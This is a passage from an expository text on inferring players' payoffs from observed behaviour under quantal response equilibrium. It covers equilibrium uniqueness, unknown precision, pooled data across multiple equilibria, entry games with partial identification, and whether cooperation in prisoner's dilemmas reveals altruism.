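Until the precision β reaches about 3.6, the stag hunt has a single equilibrium, in which the hunters nearly always choose the hare. Noise makes the partner less reliable, which favours the safer action. Above that value, two more equilibria appear, and as β grows they approach the mixed and stag equilibria of the noiseless game.

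In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, a game can still have several QREs, even though each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the current state and the agent's own action. This restriction makes the QRE unique in a one-shot game, because no player's best action depends on what the others do. But in a Markov game, two players who choose the same side could move to a state that rewards both of them, whatever they do there. Their first choice is then the matching game again, which has three equilibria when precision is high enough.

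In a two-player zero-sum game, however, the QRE is always unique. If both players have the same precision, we can add each player's entropy bonus to their own payoff and subtract it from the other's. The game stays zero-sum, and the subtraction does not affect anyone's choices. The earlier argument for zero-sum games then applies. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, so is (x′, y), which makes x and x′ both best responses to y. With an entropy bonus there is only one best response, so x and x′ are the same.

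Leonardos and colleagues extend this to networks in which each player plays a two-player game against every neighbour, using the same strategy in all of them, and some weighted sum of all players' payoffs is always zero. Such networks can have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, but they have only one QRE if every player's choices are noisy. The proof uses players who gradually learn which actions give higher payoffs. Under a suitable measure of distance, their behaviour always moves closer to a given QRE. If there were a second QRE, the behaviour of players who started there would not change, so a second QRE cannot exist.

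Because logit choices depend only on payoff differences, the QRE is also unique in any game that is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

Yu and colleagues show that the QRE of a general-sum game with any number of players is unique if C + Cᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. Here C is the matrix made up of the tables C_ij, which list the costs that player j's actions impose on player i. This sufficient condition is restrictive in games with ordinary payoff tables, where a player's own mix of actions imposes no extra cost. The blocks C_ii are then zero, so C_ij must equal −C_jiᵀ for every pair of players. Each pair must therefore be playing a zero-sum game, apart from costs that depend only on a player's own action. The condition allows some common interest only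 if players face a cost for concentrating on one action, as a population does when its members crowd onto the same road.

Enough noise also guarantees uniqueness. In a two-by-two game, let k₁ be how much the first player's gain from one action over the other changes when the second player switches action, and define k₂ the same way for the second player. A small change in one player's probability changes the other's by at most β|k|/4 times as much. If

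β < 4 / √|k₁k₂|,

the players' reactions to each other die out, and there is only one equilibrium. In the matching game both k's are 2, which gives exactly the threshold of β = 2. In the stag hunt both are 4, so the formula guarantees uniqueness only below β = 1, well short of the actual threshold of 3.6. If the k's have opposite signs, as in matching pennies, the equilibrium is unique at any precision.

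Even when the QRE is unique, players may not reach it, because QRE also assumes that each player correctly anticipates how often the others choose each action. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, ask what players could work out if they knew only the distribution of the noise and that everyone responds optimally to it. In some games this reasoning leads to the QRE. But in a lopsided version of matching pennies, where the row player wins 9 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, the same reasoning rules out almost nothing, even though the QRE is unique.

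### When uniqueness matters

An observer who wants to infer payoffs from one well-observed policy does not need the equilibrium to be unique. The logit equations hold at every equilibrium, so the observer can use whichever one the players are in. Suppose that a match is worth an unknown amount v. Players who choose left with probability 0.93 must have

βv = ln(0.93/0.07) / (2 × 0.93 − 1) = 3.0,

and players who choose left with probability 0.07 give the same answer. Only the middle equilibrium is uninformative. At p = 1/2 both sides of the equation are zero, so any value of v fits.

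The observer does have to avoid pooling data from pairs in different equilibria. Suppose 60% of pairs are in the equilibrium where left is common and 40% are in the other. Overall, the players choose left about 59% of the time. Treating that rate as the result of a single equilibrium gives βv = 2.0 instead of the true value, 3.0.

However, to predict behaviour after a change, the observer needs to know which equilibrium the players will reach. Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt has only one equilibrium at the original precisions of 0.5 and 1. If both hunters became more careful, raising their precision to 4, there would be three equilibria, in which they choose the stag almost always, 13% of the time or 3% of the time. Even accurate estimates of the payoff differences from their earlier behaviour would not determine which of these would occur. The same problem can arise when Villin and Dimitrakakis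 use inferred rewards to generate behaviour at new levels of altruism.

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, show that the outcome can depend on history. In their example, two players get 10 and 2 if both choose the first action, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Their precisions are 1 and 0.5. The players start in an equilibrium where they choose the first action with probabilities 0.05 and 0.14. The first player's precision then falls, making their choices noisier, until only one equilibrium is left. When it rises back to 1, the first player chooses the first action with probability 0.997. The payoffs and precisions are the same as at the start, so an observer could not predict from them alone which equilibrium the players would be in. An observer who knew the payoffs could, however, calculate the same precisions from either equilibrium.

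### When the precision is unknown

So far we have assumed the observer knows β, but in practice it is usually unknown. The logit formula contains only the product of β and the payoffs, so a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, resolve this in zero-sum games by fixing the overall size of the payoff weights at ‖θ‖ = 1. The data then determine both the weights and the precision if the rank condition holds and the players are not choosing completely at random. In simulations with a true precision of 0.5 and 10,000 observations, their method's average error in the weights was 0.12, compared with 0.14 for a method that was given the correct precision. The second method's error rose to 0.50 when it was given a precision of 1, and to 1.04 when it was given 0.25.

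These last two errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Doubling the assumed precision halves the inferred weights, and halving it doubles them. If the true weights have a total size of 1, the resulting errors are 0.5 and 1. Virk and colleagues' method avoided such errors because it was given the correct total size of the weights instead of the correct precision. When they gave it a wrong size, between a tenth and ten times the true size, the estimated precision was wrong by a matching factor, but the estimated relative importance of the features stayed accurate.

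In a general-sum game, the players may have different precisions, so each player's payoffs have a separate unknown scale, and the split into team and zero-sum parts is again arbitrary.

An observer who assumes the wrong precisions can even infer the wrong kind of game. Suppose the observer knows that the payoffs of Freihaut and Ramponi's hunters are symmetric but assumes that both hunters have a precision of 1. Replacing 0.5 with 1 in the first equation gives A − B = 0.44 and C − D = 7.94, instead of 3 and −1. The observer would conclude that a hunter prefers the stag whatever the partner does, which would rule out hunting hares together as an equilibrium of the noiseless game.

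The logit form is also an assumption. Suppose a player makes one choice correctly 99% of the time and another 60% of the time. Under logit noise, the payoff difference in the first choice is 11.3 times as large as in the second. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it is only 9.2 times as large. This discrepancy is modest, but less regular noise can distort the inferred payoffs much more. Liu and Maccheroni cite a result by Philip Haile and colleagues that, without restrictions on the noise, any behaviour in a one-shot game is consistent with QRE.

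For example, suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate 90% of the time. If they are selfish, logit noise cannot explain this, because at any precision they would defect more than half the time. But another kind of noise can. Suppose random influences add 3 to the appeal of cooperating nine times out of ten and subtract 27 the rest of the time. These influences average zero but always outweigh the gain from defecting, which is at most 2, so selfish players would cooperate exactly 90% of the time.

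## What happens when demonstrations from several groups are pooled?

Observers often pool demonstrations from many groups because they have too few from any one group. In the earlier matching game, where players with a precision of 3 choose left either 93% or 7% of the time, pooling an uneven mixture of pairs made the incentive to match look weaker than it was. An even mixture can hide the incentive completely, because players then choose left 50% of the time overall.

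A method that assumes a single equilibrium would treat every player as indifferent between left and right, and if it also favours small rewards, it would find no incentive to coordinate. Chance variation can even reverse the apparent incentive. Suppose the first player of each pair chose left in 51% of the recordings and the second in 49%. If v is the value of a match, both players' logit equations then give βv = −2 instead of 3, as if the players wanted to avoid matching.

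In the stag hunt, pooling can rule out the true payoffs. At a precision of 4, hunters choose the stag 97% of the time in one equilibrium and almost never in another. If half the groups are in each equilibrium, the overall rate is 49%. But with the true payoffs, a hunter whose partner chose the stag 49% of the time would choose it less than 2% of the time. An observer who assumed that all the groups were in the same equilibrium would therefore reject the true payoffs and infer that the stag and the hare were about equally attractive.

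The pooled matching data contain a sign that something is wrong. Partners match 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²), but they would match only half the time if each independently chose left with probability 50%.

### Correlation as evidence of incentives

The excess of matches also shows that the players want to match. If they wanted to differ, one player would choose left 93% of the time and the other 7% in each of the two equilibria. Each player would again choose left 50% of the time overall, but they would match only 13% of the time.

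| Groups in the data | Each player chooses left | Players match | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one equilibrium at 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Players want to match, two equilibria | 50% | 87% | 0.18 |
| Players want to differ, two equilibria | 50% | 13% | −0.18 |

De Paula and Tang (2011), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games with Incomplete Information*, turned this observation into a general test. Each player chooses between two actions, 1 and 0. Player i's payoff from action 1, relative to action 0, is

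u_i + δ_i Σ_j≠i D_j − ε_i,

where D_j is 1 if player j chooses action 1 and 0 otherwise. The interaction effect δ_i is positive if player i wants to do what the others do and negative if player i wants to do the opposite. Only player i knows ε_i, which might be a passing mood or a temporary cost. In equilibrium, player i chooses action 1 with probability

p_i = F_i(u_i + δ_i Σ_j≠i p_j),

where F_i is the distribution of ε_i. With a logistic distribution, this is the logit QRE.

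The test assumes that the players' private information is independent. Within a single equilibrium their actions are then independent too, because nobody's choice depends on anything the others know privately. Correlation in the pooled data must therefore come from mixing equilibria. Because F_i is increasing, a player with a positive δ_i chooses action 1 more often in the equilibria where the others choose it more often. A player with a negative δ_i chooses it less often there. The covariance between D_i and the total for the other players therefore has the same sign as δ_i. With two players and two equilibria, a and b, it equals

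λ(1 − λ)(p₁ᵃ − p₁ᵇ)(p₂ᵃ − p₂ᵇ),

where λ is the share of groups in equilibrium a. In the matching game this is ¼ × 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.18.

The test does not require the observer to know the payoffs, the distribution of the private information or how groups arrive at one equilibrium or another, but it gives only a sign. The frequencies of the four outcomes of a two-player game give three independent numbers, while a mixture of two equilibria has five unknowns: two choice probabilities in each equilibrium, and the share of groups in one of them. De Paula and Tang prove that without further assumptions, the observer cannot recover the payoffs from such a mixture.

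The sign also gives no information about the nonstrategic component, since δ_i measures only how the others' actions change the difference between a player's two options. δ_i is positive in both the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, and negative for two drivers who each want to go when the other waits, so its sign does not distinguish friends from rivals. The sign does rule out two-player conflicts like matching pennies, which have only one equilibrium and so would produce no correlation.

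If there are three or more players, some may behave the same way in every equilibrium. In an example by de Paula and Tang, each of three players prefers not to do what the others do. In one equilibrium, the second player chooses action 1 with probability 0.78 and the third with probability 0.01. These probabilities are swapped in the other equilibrium, while the first player's is 0.06 in both. In simulations with 1,000 games per dataset, the test found the correct negative sign for the second and third players every time, but was inconclusive for the first in almost nine cases out of ten.

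A lack of correlation is therefore not evidence that players ignore each other. Players in the matching game always want to match, but the game has only one equilibrium up to a precision of 2. In such cases, the observer can still find the sign of δ_i by using a variable that affects the other players' payoffs but not player i's, such as a rival's labour costs. When the variable changes, the others behave differently, and player i's response shows the sign. This test needs more data. In simulations with 5,000 games and fairly weak interactions, it found the right sign in 30% to 48% of datasets, depending on the player and the circumstances, and the wrong sign in less than 1%. With 10,000 games, it found the right sign in 48% to 72%.

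### Hidden differences between groups

Unobserved differences between groups can produce the same correlation without any interaction. Suppose that players do not care whether they match, but the left side is better paved for half the groups and the right side is better paved for the other half. If players choose the better side 93% of the time, the observer sees the same frequencies as in the matching game with two equilibria. An observer who does not know about the paving would wrongly conclude that the players want to match.

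Private information can also be correlated within a group. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, give the example of friends, who may behave alike because they influence one another or because people with similar tastes become friends. They show that if private information can be correlated in any way, a binary game can explain almost any pattern of choices. To separate influence from similarity, they need variables that affect only one player's payoff and are unrelated to the players' private information.

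De Paula and Tang offer a partial remedy for observers who see each group more than once. If a group stays in the same equilibrium, the observer can pair the first player's action on one day with the second player's action on another. Anything that affected both players on only one day then no longer creates a correlation between the paired actions, and the correlation that remains comes from differences between groups. The remedy does not remove the effect of lasting differences such as the paving, because these affect both players every day.

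An observer with enough observations of each group does not need to pool them. The observer could see that some groups choose left 93% of the time and others 7%, and infer incentives from each group separately. But the observer would not know whether the groups had different conventions or different circumstances unless someone moved players between them.

### The timing of radio commercials

Radio stations compete for listeners, but they may all benefit from playing commercials at the same time, because listeners then gain nothing by changing station. Advertisers would like this too. However, if listeners respond by switching the radio off, stations may do better to alternate. Sweeting (2009), in *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials*, used differences between markets to estimate which incentive is stronger. Stations preferred to play their commercials at the same time, although their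 coordination was far from perfect. The preference was stronger during commuting hours and in smaller markets.

Sweeting assumed that each station cares equally about all the others in its market and that the equilibria are symmetric. De Paula and Tang dropped both assumptions and applied their test to the same data, which record what stations broadcast on 59 days in 2001. They checked whether each of the three largest stations in each market was playing commercials at five minutes to the hour, which happened 28% of the time. Because songs and news items vary in length, each station plausibly has private information about when it can fit in a break.

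The table gives a statistic that combines the correlations for the three stations. A value above 7.81 rejects the hypothesis of a single equilibrium at the 5% level. For the last column, the researchers matched the largest station's choice on one day with the second-largest station's choice a day earlier and the third-largest station's choice two days earlier.

| Hour | Games | Same day | Different days |
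|---|---|---|---|
| Noon–1 p.m. | 6,534 | 3.86 | 2.20 |
| 4–5 p.m. | 6,562 | 13.51 | 27.27 |
| 5–6 p.m. | 6,536 | 21.35 | 10.13 |
| 9–10 p.m. | 6,520 | 4.23 | 1.05 |

In the two late-afternoon hours, all three stations had significant positive correlations with the others on the same day, so each appears to want to play commercials when the others do. The results for different days make it unlikely that events disrupting every station's schedule on one day caused the correlation. When the researchers divided the markets into three groups by size, only the smallest markets gave significant results. The statistics for those markets were 19.06 and 26.07 in the late afternoon, and no other combination of hour and market size gave a value above 5.

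A lasting difference between cities could still explain the pattern, for example if stations in some cities all broke for traffic reports at the same fixed time. But it would have to matter mostly in small markets and in the late afternoon. A wish to coordinate is a simpler explanation for both, because drivers are more likely to change station than to switch off, and a small market has fewer other stations to choose from. The weak results at noon and in the evening do not show that stations were indifferent then, since a mild wish to coordinate may leave only one equilibrium.

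### When either firm could enter alone

Stations do not know exactly when their rivals will break for commercials. In other games, such as airlines deciding which routes to serve, it may be more realistic to assume that the players know one another's payoffs and only the observer does not. Actions can then be correlated even in a single equilibrium, because each player responds to circumstances of the others that the observer cannot see. The sign test therefore no longer works.

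Two-firm entry games like the one described earlier have two pure equilibria in markets where either firm could make a profit alone but not alongside its rival. A different firm enters in each equilibrium. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete because it predicts more than one outcome for some values of the firms' hidden profits.

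An observer can avoid the problem by counting entrants, since exactly one firm enters in both equilibria. Counting ignores which firm entered, and it may fail with three firms. For example, a market might support either one large airline or two small ones, so the number of entrants would differ between equilibria.

Another option is to accept that the model gives only a range for some frequencies. Let a_i be the probability that firm i would profit if it entered alone, and b_i the probability that it would profit even if its rival also entered. If the hidden parts of the firms' profits are independent, both firms enter with probability b₁b₂, and neither enters with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

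Firm 1 is certain to be the only entrant in two situations: when it could profit alone and firm 2 could not, and when it could profit in any case and firm 2 could profit only alone. Together these have probability a₁(1 − a₂) + b₁(a₂ − b₂). Firm 1 may also be the only entrant when each firm could profit only alone, which has probability (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂). Adding this gives the upper bound, so

a₁(1 − a₂) + b₁(a₂ − b₂) ≤ Pr(only firm 1 enters) ≤ a₁(1 − b₂).

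Now suppose the observer finds that both firms enter 16% of markets, only firm 1 enters 48%, only firm 2 enters 32%, and neither enters 4%. To keep the example short, suppose also that the firms are equally likely to be profitable alone. The last figure then gives (1 − a)² = 0.04, so a = 0.8 for both, and the first gives b₁b₂ = 0.16. The bounds become

0.8b₁ ≤ 0.48 ≤ 0.8(1 − b₂),

so b₁ is at most 0.6 and b₂ is at most 0.4. Since their product is 0.16, b₁ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and b₂ between 0.27 and 0.4.

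If the hidden part of each firm's profit follows a standard normal distribution, these probabilities can be converted into payoffs. Firm 2's entry lowers firm 1's profit by 0.59 to 1.09 standard deviations of the hidden part, and firm 1's entry lowers firm 2's by 1.09 to 1.46. The losses are partially identified, so unlimited data would narrow them to a set but not to single values. At one end of the set, the firms are equally vulnerable to entry, and firm 1 happens to get every market that could go to either firm. At the other end, firm 1 is much less vulnerable, and firm 2 gets all of those markets. The same ambiguity arises with the driver who always yields, who may be timid or following a convention, but here the data limit how large or small each loss can be.

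### Estimates for American airlines

In *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) extended these bounds to games with more players. Their data cover 2,742 US markets in the second quarter of 2001, where a market is a trip between two airports. The players are American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of four medium-sized airlines and a group of small low-cost carriers, so each market has 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of entrants.

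Formulas for 64 outcomes would be unmanageable, so the researchers used simulation. For each set of payoff parameters they tried, they drew the hidden parts of profits many times and found all the pure equilibria for each draw. The lower bound for an outcome was the share of draws in which it was the only equilibrium, and the upper bound was the share in which it was one of the equilibria or the only one. They searched for the parameters that brought the observed frequencies closest to lying within these bounds. The method allows different markets to select equilibria in different ways, and the observer doesn't need to know beforehand whether one airline's entry helps or hurts another.

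Ciliberto and Tamer found that an airline's entry reduced its rivals' profits by more if the airline served a larger share of the routes from the airports concerned. The effects of American, Delta and United on their rivals also differed from those of Southwest and the low-cost carriers. A model in which every competitor has the same effect would not capture these differences. Ciliberto and Tamer also used their estimates to predict that airlines would serve more markets from Dallas Love Field if the government repealed the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from that airport.

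These conclusions do not depend on a rule for selecting equilibria, but they depend on other assumptions. The researchers specified a linear formula for profits and a family of distributions for the hidden parts, left out mixed equilibria, and assumed that some variables affect only one airline's profits. Ciliberto and Tamer prove for two firms that if such variables can take extreme values, the data determine the payoffs exactly, for much the same reason as in Kashaev and Salcedo's test. Less extreme variation still narrows the set of payoffs consistent with the data.

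The set can also be wider than necessary, because the bounds treat each outcome separately and ignore that the probabilities of selecting the different equilibria must add up to one. Some parameters may satisfy every bound even though no selection rule could reconcile them with the data. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a survey of such methods, calls such a set an outer region. An outer region is easier to compute and never excludes the true parameters if the other assumptions hold, but it gives less precise predictions and is less likely to reveal that the model is wrong.

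Price data can add information about payoffs, but the markets that airlines enter are not a random sample. *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer, 2016) models entry and pricing together and finds that ignoring the choice to enter makes demand appear more sensitive to price than it is.

### Adding a selection rule to the model

The alternative is to specify how players select an equilibrium and estimate the payoffs under that rule. Ciliberto and Tamer describe an early model by Paul Bjorn and Quang Vuong in which each equilibrium has a constant probability of being selected, and later work by Patrick Bajari, Han Hong and Stephen Ryan that lets the probabilities vary more flexibly. Given such a rule, the model predicts a single probability for each outcome, so the observer can use standard statistical methods.

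In the entry example, each selection rule turns the range of possible losses into a single pair of numbers. The last column shows how often firm 2 would enter if a regulator required firm 1 to serve every market.

| Who enters when either firm could | Firm 1's loss from competition | Firm 2's loss from competition | Firm 2 enters alongside firm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always firm 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 40% |
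| Each firm half the time | 0.81 | 1.33 | 31% |
| Always firm 2 | 0.59 | 1.46 | 27% |

All three rules reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so the data can't show which is right. An observer who assumed that each firm enters half the time would report precise losses and a precise forecast of 31%. More data would make both look more certain without making the assumed rule more likely to be right. The bounds would give a less precise but safer forecast of 27% to 40%.

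A selection rule is more useful when it can be estimated from the data. In the matching game, suppose the observer assumes that all groups have the same payoffs and that the two equilibria mirror each other, but estimates the share of groups in each equilibrium from the data. If p is the probability of left in one equilibrium, players match with probability p² + (1 − p)² in both. A match rate of 87% gives p = 0.93 or 0.07, and either value gives the correct answer, βv = 3.0. Because players choose left 50% of the time overall, the groups must be evenly divided between the equilibria. Sweeting similarly estimated the probabilities of two equilibria along with the stations' payoffs.

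This recovers the incentive that pooling concealed, but only because the observer assumed that the groups differ in no other way. Given data from the groups with unevenly paved roads, the same method would also give βv = 3.0, although those players have no wish to match. Molinari's survey describes an approach that makes this dependence visible by first establishing what can be concluded from the data under the weakest assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the set.

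## Does cooperation show concern for others?

Two people who cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma may care about each other, or each may only want to avoid retaliation. Both explanations can fit the same choices. To compare them, we first need a measure of how much a player cares about the other.

### Altruism as a weight on another's payoff

The usual measure is the altruism weight λ, which is how much a player values another's payoff relative to their own. If player i earns u_i and the other player earns u_j, player i tries to maximise

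u_i + λ_i u_j.

A selfish player has a weight λ of zero, a helpful one has a positive λ and a hostile one has a negative λ. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma have the same λ, their payoffs change as follows.

| Row player, column player | Original payoffs | Payoffs with altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 + 3λ, 3 + 3λ |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 5λ, 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5, 5λ |
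| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 + λ, 1 + λ |

Cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, so it is worthwhile if λ is at least 1/4. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so it is worthwhile only if λ is at least 2/3.

Both players therefore defect when λ is below 1/4 and cooperate when it is above 2/3. Between these values, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The game has two pure equilibria in this range, each with one cooperator and one defector. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability (4λ − 1)/(1 + λ), which is 2/3 when λ = 1/2.

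An observer who knows the original payoffs and assumes a pure Nash equilibrium can put bounds on each player's altruism weight from a single round. If both players cooperate, both weights are at least 2/3. If only one does, the cooperator's weight is at least 1/4 and the defector's is at most 2/3. One-sided cooperation is therefore consistent with a devoted player paired with a selfish one, but also with two players who both have a weight of 1/2.

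*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives two thresholds for λ, the weight a player puts on the other's payoff relative to their own, in any prisoner's dilemma. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. Cooperating with a defector requires λ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P), and cooperating with a cooperator requires λ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

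The order of the thresholds depends on the payoffs. If T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0, a player needs a weight of only 1/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, but a weight of 1 to cooperate with a defector. Two players with λ = 1/2 are then in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Two equally altruistic pairs could therefore behave in opposite ways. (Hashidate's proposition for this case has the outcomes reversed, so that selfish players would cooperate.)

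Players may also be unsure how altruistic the other is. Someone who expects the other to cooperate with probability q will cooperate in the original game if

λ ≥ (1 + q)/(4 − q),

which is 3/7 when q = 1/2. In the second game the threshold is (2 − q)/(2 + q), which falls as q rises, so players who expect cooperation are more willing to cooperate. Hashidate shows that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, with a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium for the same payoffs and the same distribution of altruism. An observer who does not know what the players expect can therefore put only loose limits on their altruism.

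### How selfish players sustain cooperation

Now suppose that two selfish players repeat the original game, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. This strategy is called grim trigger. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ),

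which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible because when one player defects forever, the other can do no better than to defect as well. The discount factor can stand for patience or for the probability that the game continues after each round.

If both players follow grim trigger, they always cooperate. So do two players with altruism weights above 2/3, who would cooperate whatever happened. The pairs differ only in how they would respond to a defection, so a record without defections cannot distinguish them.

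Altruism and the threat of retaliation can also work together. For weights between 0 and 1/4, the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger sustains cooperation is

(2 − 3λ)/(4 − λ).

The minimum discount factor at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation falls from 1/2 for selfish players to 1/3 for players who put a weight of λ = 1/4 on each other's payoffs. An observer who does not know how patient the players are therefore cannot work out λ from their cooperation, even assuming that they use grim trigger.

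Repetition supports many other patterns. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than they could guarantee on their own, which is 1 in this game. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other defects every fourth round. Their average payoffs would be 2.25 and 3.5, so the first player would prefer this arrangement to mutual defection. An observer might conclude that the first player is kinder, although both could be selfish.

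### Does cooperation follow the incentives?

If people cooperated only out of altruism, the possibility of retaliation should not matter much. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this by pooling 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma. After each round of a repeated game, a computer ended the game with a fixed probability, so nobody knew which round would be the last. People played several such games with different partners. The table shows how many cooperated in the opening round, depending on whether players who cared only about money could sustain cooperation in equilibrium.

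| Repeated game | Cooperation could be an equilibrium | Cooperation could not be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | 34% |
| Seventh | 49% | 14% |
| Fifteenth | 53% | 17% |

With experience, most people stopped cooperating where future play gave them no reason to. The 14% to 17% who continued might be altruists, or they might still have misunderstood the game. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, about half of the players still defected, as one would expect in a game with both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria. In the seventh game, the cooperation rate was 56% when cooperation was also risk-dominant over permanent defection and 16% when it was not.

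People's strategies also suggest that they were prepared to retaliate. Dal Bó and Fréchette list estimates for 17 treatments. In 15 of them, most players used one of three strategies: always defecting, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action. The estimated share who always cooperated was 24% in one treatment and at most 8% in the other 16. But grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same actions as long as the partner cooperates, so these estimates depend on the games in which somebody defected.

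The response to incentives does not prove that cooperators are selfish either. Some people may be willing to cooperate with anyone who cooperates, even in a final round, but expect others to cooperate only when more rounds may follow, so they too would cooperate less in a one-shot game.

### Separating strategy from expectation

*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) removes the effect of expectations. In its prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first and the other responded. Before learning whether the current round was the last, the second mover chose how to respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the game continued and if it ended. Someone who cooperates with a cooperator only if the game continues must be thinking of the future, because the first mover's action is the same in both cases.

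Each player earned 22 for mutual cooperation and 15 for mutual defection. A lone defector earned 33, and a lone cooperator earned 10. The game continued with probability 0.60, just below the 0.61 that selfish players would need to sustain cooperation. Sixty of the 180 participants played this version, and the rest played control versions in which behaviour was similar. The table gives the share of second movers' choices that followed each strategy.

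| Second mover's strategy | If the game continues | If the round is the last | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Build a reputation | Copy the first mover | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Under 5% |
| Other | Various | Various | 13% |

Reputation building accounted for 57% of second movers' cooperative actions, unconditional cooperation for 17%, and strong reciprocity for 14%. Most of the cooperation in this experiment was therefore strategic, although the exact shares are uncertain because there were only 30 second movers.

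Selfish players who built a reputation even though the continuation probability was too low to support cooperation could have been relying on a few partners who reciprocate for other reasons. Reuben and Suetens calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that reputation building earns more than constant defection if just 2.8% of first movers are strong reciprocators, who reciprocate for its own sake. A few such people could therefore induce many selfish people to cooperate, so a high rate of cooperation in a group would be weak evidence of how much any one member cares about others.

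The last-round choices also test whether the altruism weight λ is fixed. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the second mover's payoff by 11 and raises the first mover's by 12, so it requires a λ of at least 11/12. Cooperating with a defector lowers the second mover's payoff by 5 and raises the first mover's by 18, so it requires a λ of only 5/18. If λ is fixed, anyone who cooperates with a cooperator in the last round should therefore also cooperate with a defector. But Reuben and Suetens found that second movers cooperated 21% of the time after cooperation and 6% after defection. No fixed λ can explain strong reciprocity, because a reciprocator's concern for the other player depends on what that player has just done.

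### Comparing the same people in two games

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, measured altruism separately from cooperation. They had 278 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and then a dictator game, in which each person divided $6 with a stranger who had no say in the split. The stranger would take part in a later experiment, so nobody could use the money to reward or punish an earlier partner.

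In the prisoner's dilemmas, cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8. The computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, and the partner could not tell whether a defection was intended. Without these errors, two cooperative players might never have had a reason to retaliate. Selfish players had a cooperative equilibrium in every treatment except the one with a benefit of 3.

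About 45% of people gave something in the dictator game, and the average gift was $1.07. In the treatment without a cooperative equilibrium, those who gave also cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, by an estimated 0.16 on a scale where 1 is constant cooperation (p = 0.045). In the other treatments the difference was 0.04 and not statistically significant, and people who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely to always defect. When researchers asked people why they cooperated, at least three-quarters rated their own long-run earnings above helping the other player.

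These results suggest that altruism matters mainly where self-interest does not already favour cooperation. The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak, however, because the difference between the two relationships was statistically significant only after Dreber and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as age and gender.

Dreber and colleagues also asked what altruism weight would explain the strategies people used. A weight of 0.22 roughly fitted the treatment without a cooperative equilibrium, although a player would need a weight of 2/3 to cooperate in a single round of that game. Mild altruism can be enough in a repeated game because the partner may return some of the cooperation. But a weight of 0.22 predicted too much cooperation when the benefit was 8. It favoured strategies such as always cooperating, which only 6% of people used in that treatment.

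Selfishness did not fully explain people's behaviour either. With a benefit of 8, about 23% of people always defected, although this earned them an average of 21 units, compared with nearly 30 for a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. Dreber and colleagues think these players probably had mistaken beliefs about how others would respond. An observer who assumed their beliefs were correct might instead infer that they were hostile, because they gave up money and their partners also earned less.

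### What people choose when nobody can retaliate

Dictator games remove strategic motives because the other player is passive. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), people chose between two allocations, each with a payoff from 1 to 5 for themselves and for another person. The payoffs were random and covered all 625 combinations. Most people placed a reliably positive value on a stranger's payoff, but they valued their own about nine times as much.

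A ratio of nine to one corresponds to a λ of about 0.11, which is too low for cooperation in a single round of the original prisoner's dilemma. This comparison is rough because Stanley and colleagues' model also includes separate aversions to being ahead and to being behind, and allows sensitivity to payoffs to change with their size. People disliked being ahead more than being behind, so a typical person's effective concern for someone worse off would be greater than 0.11 suggests.

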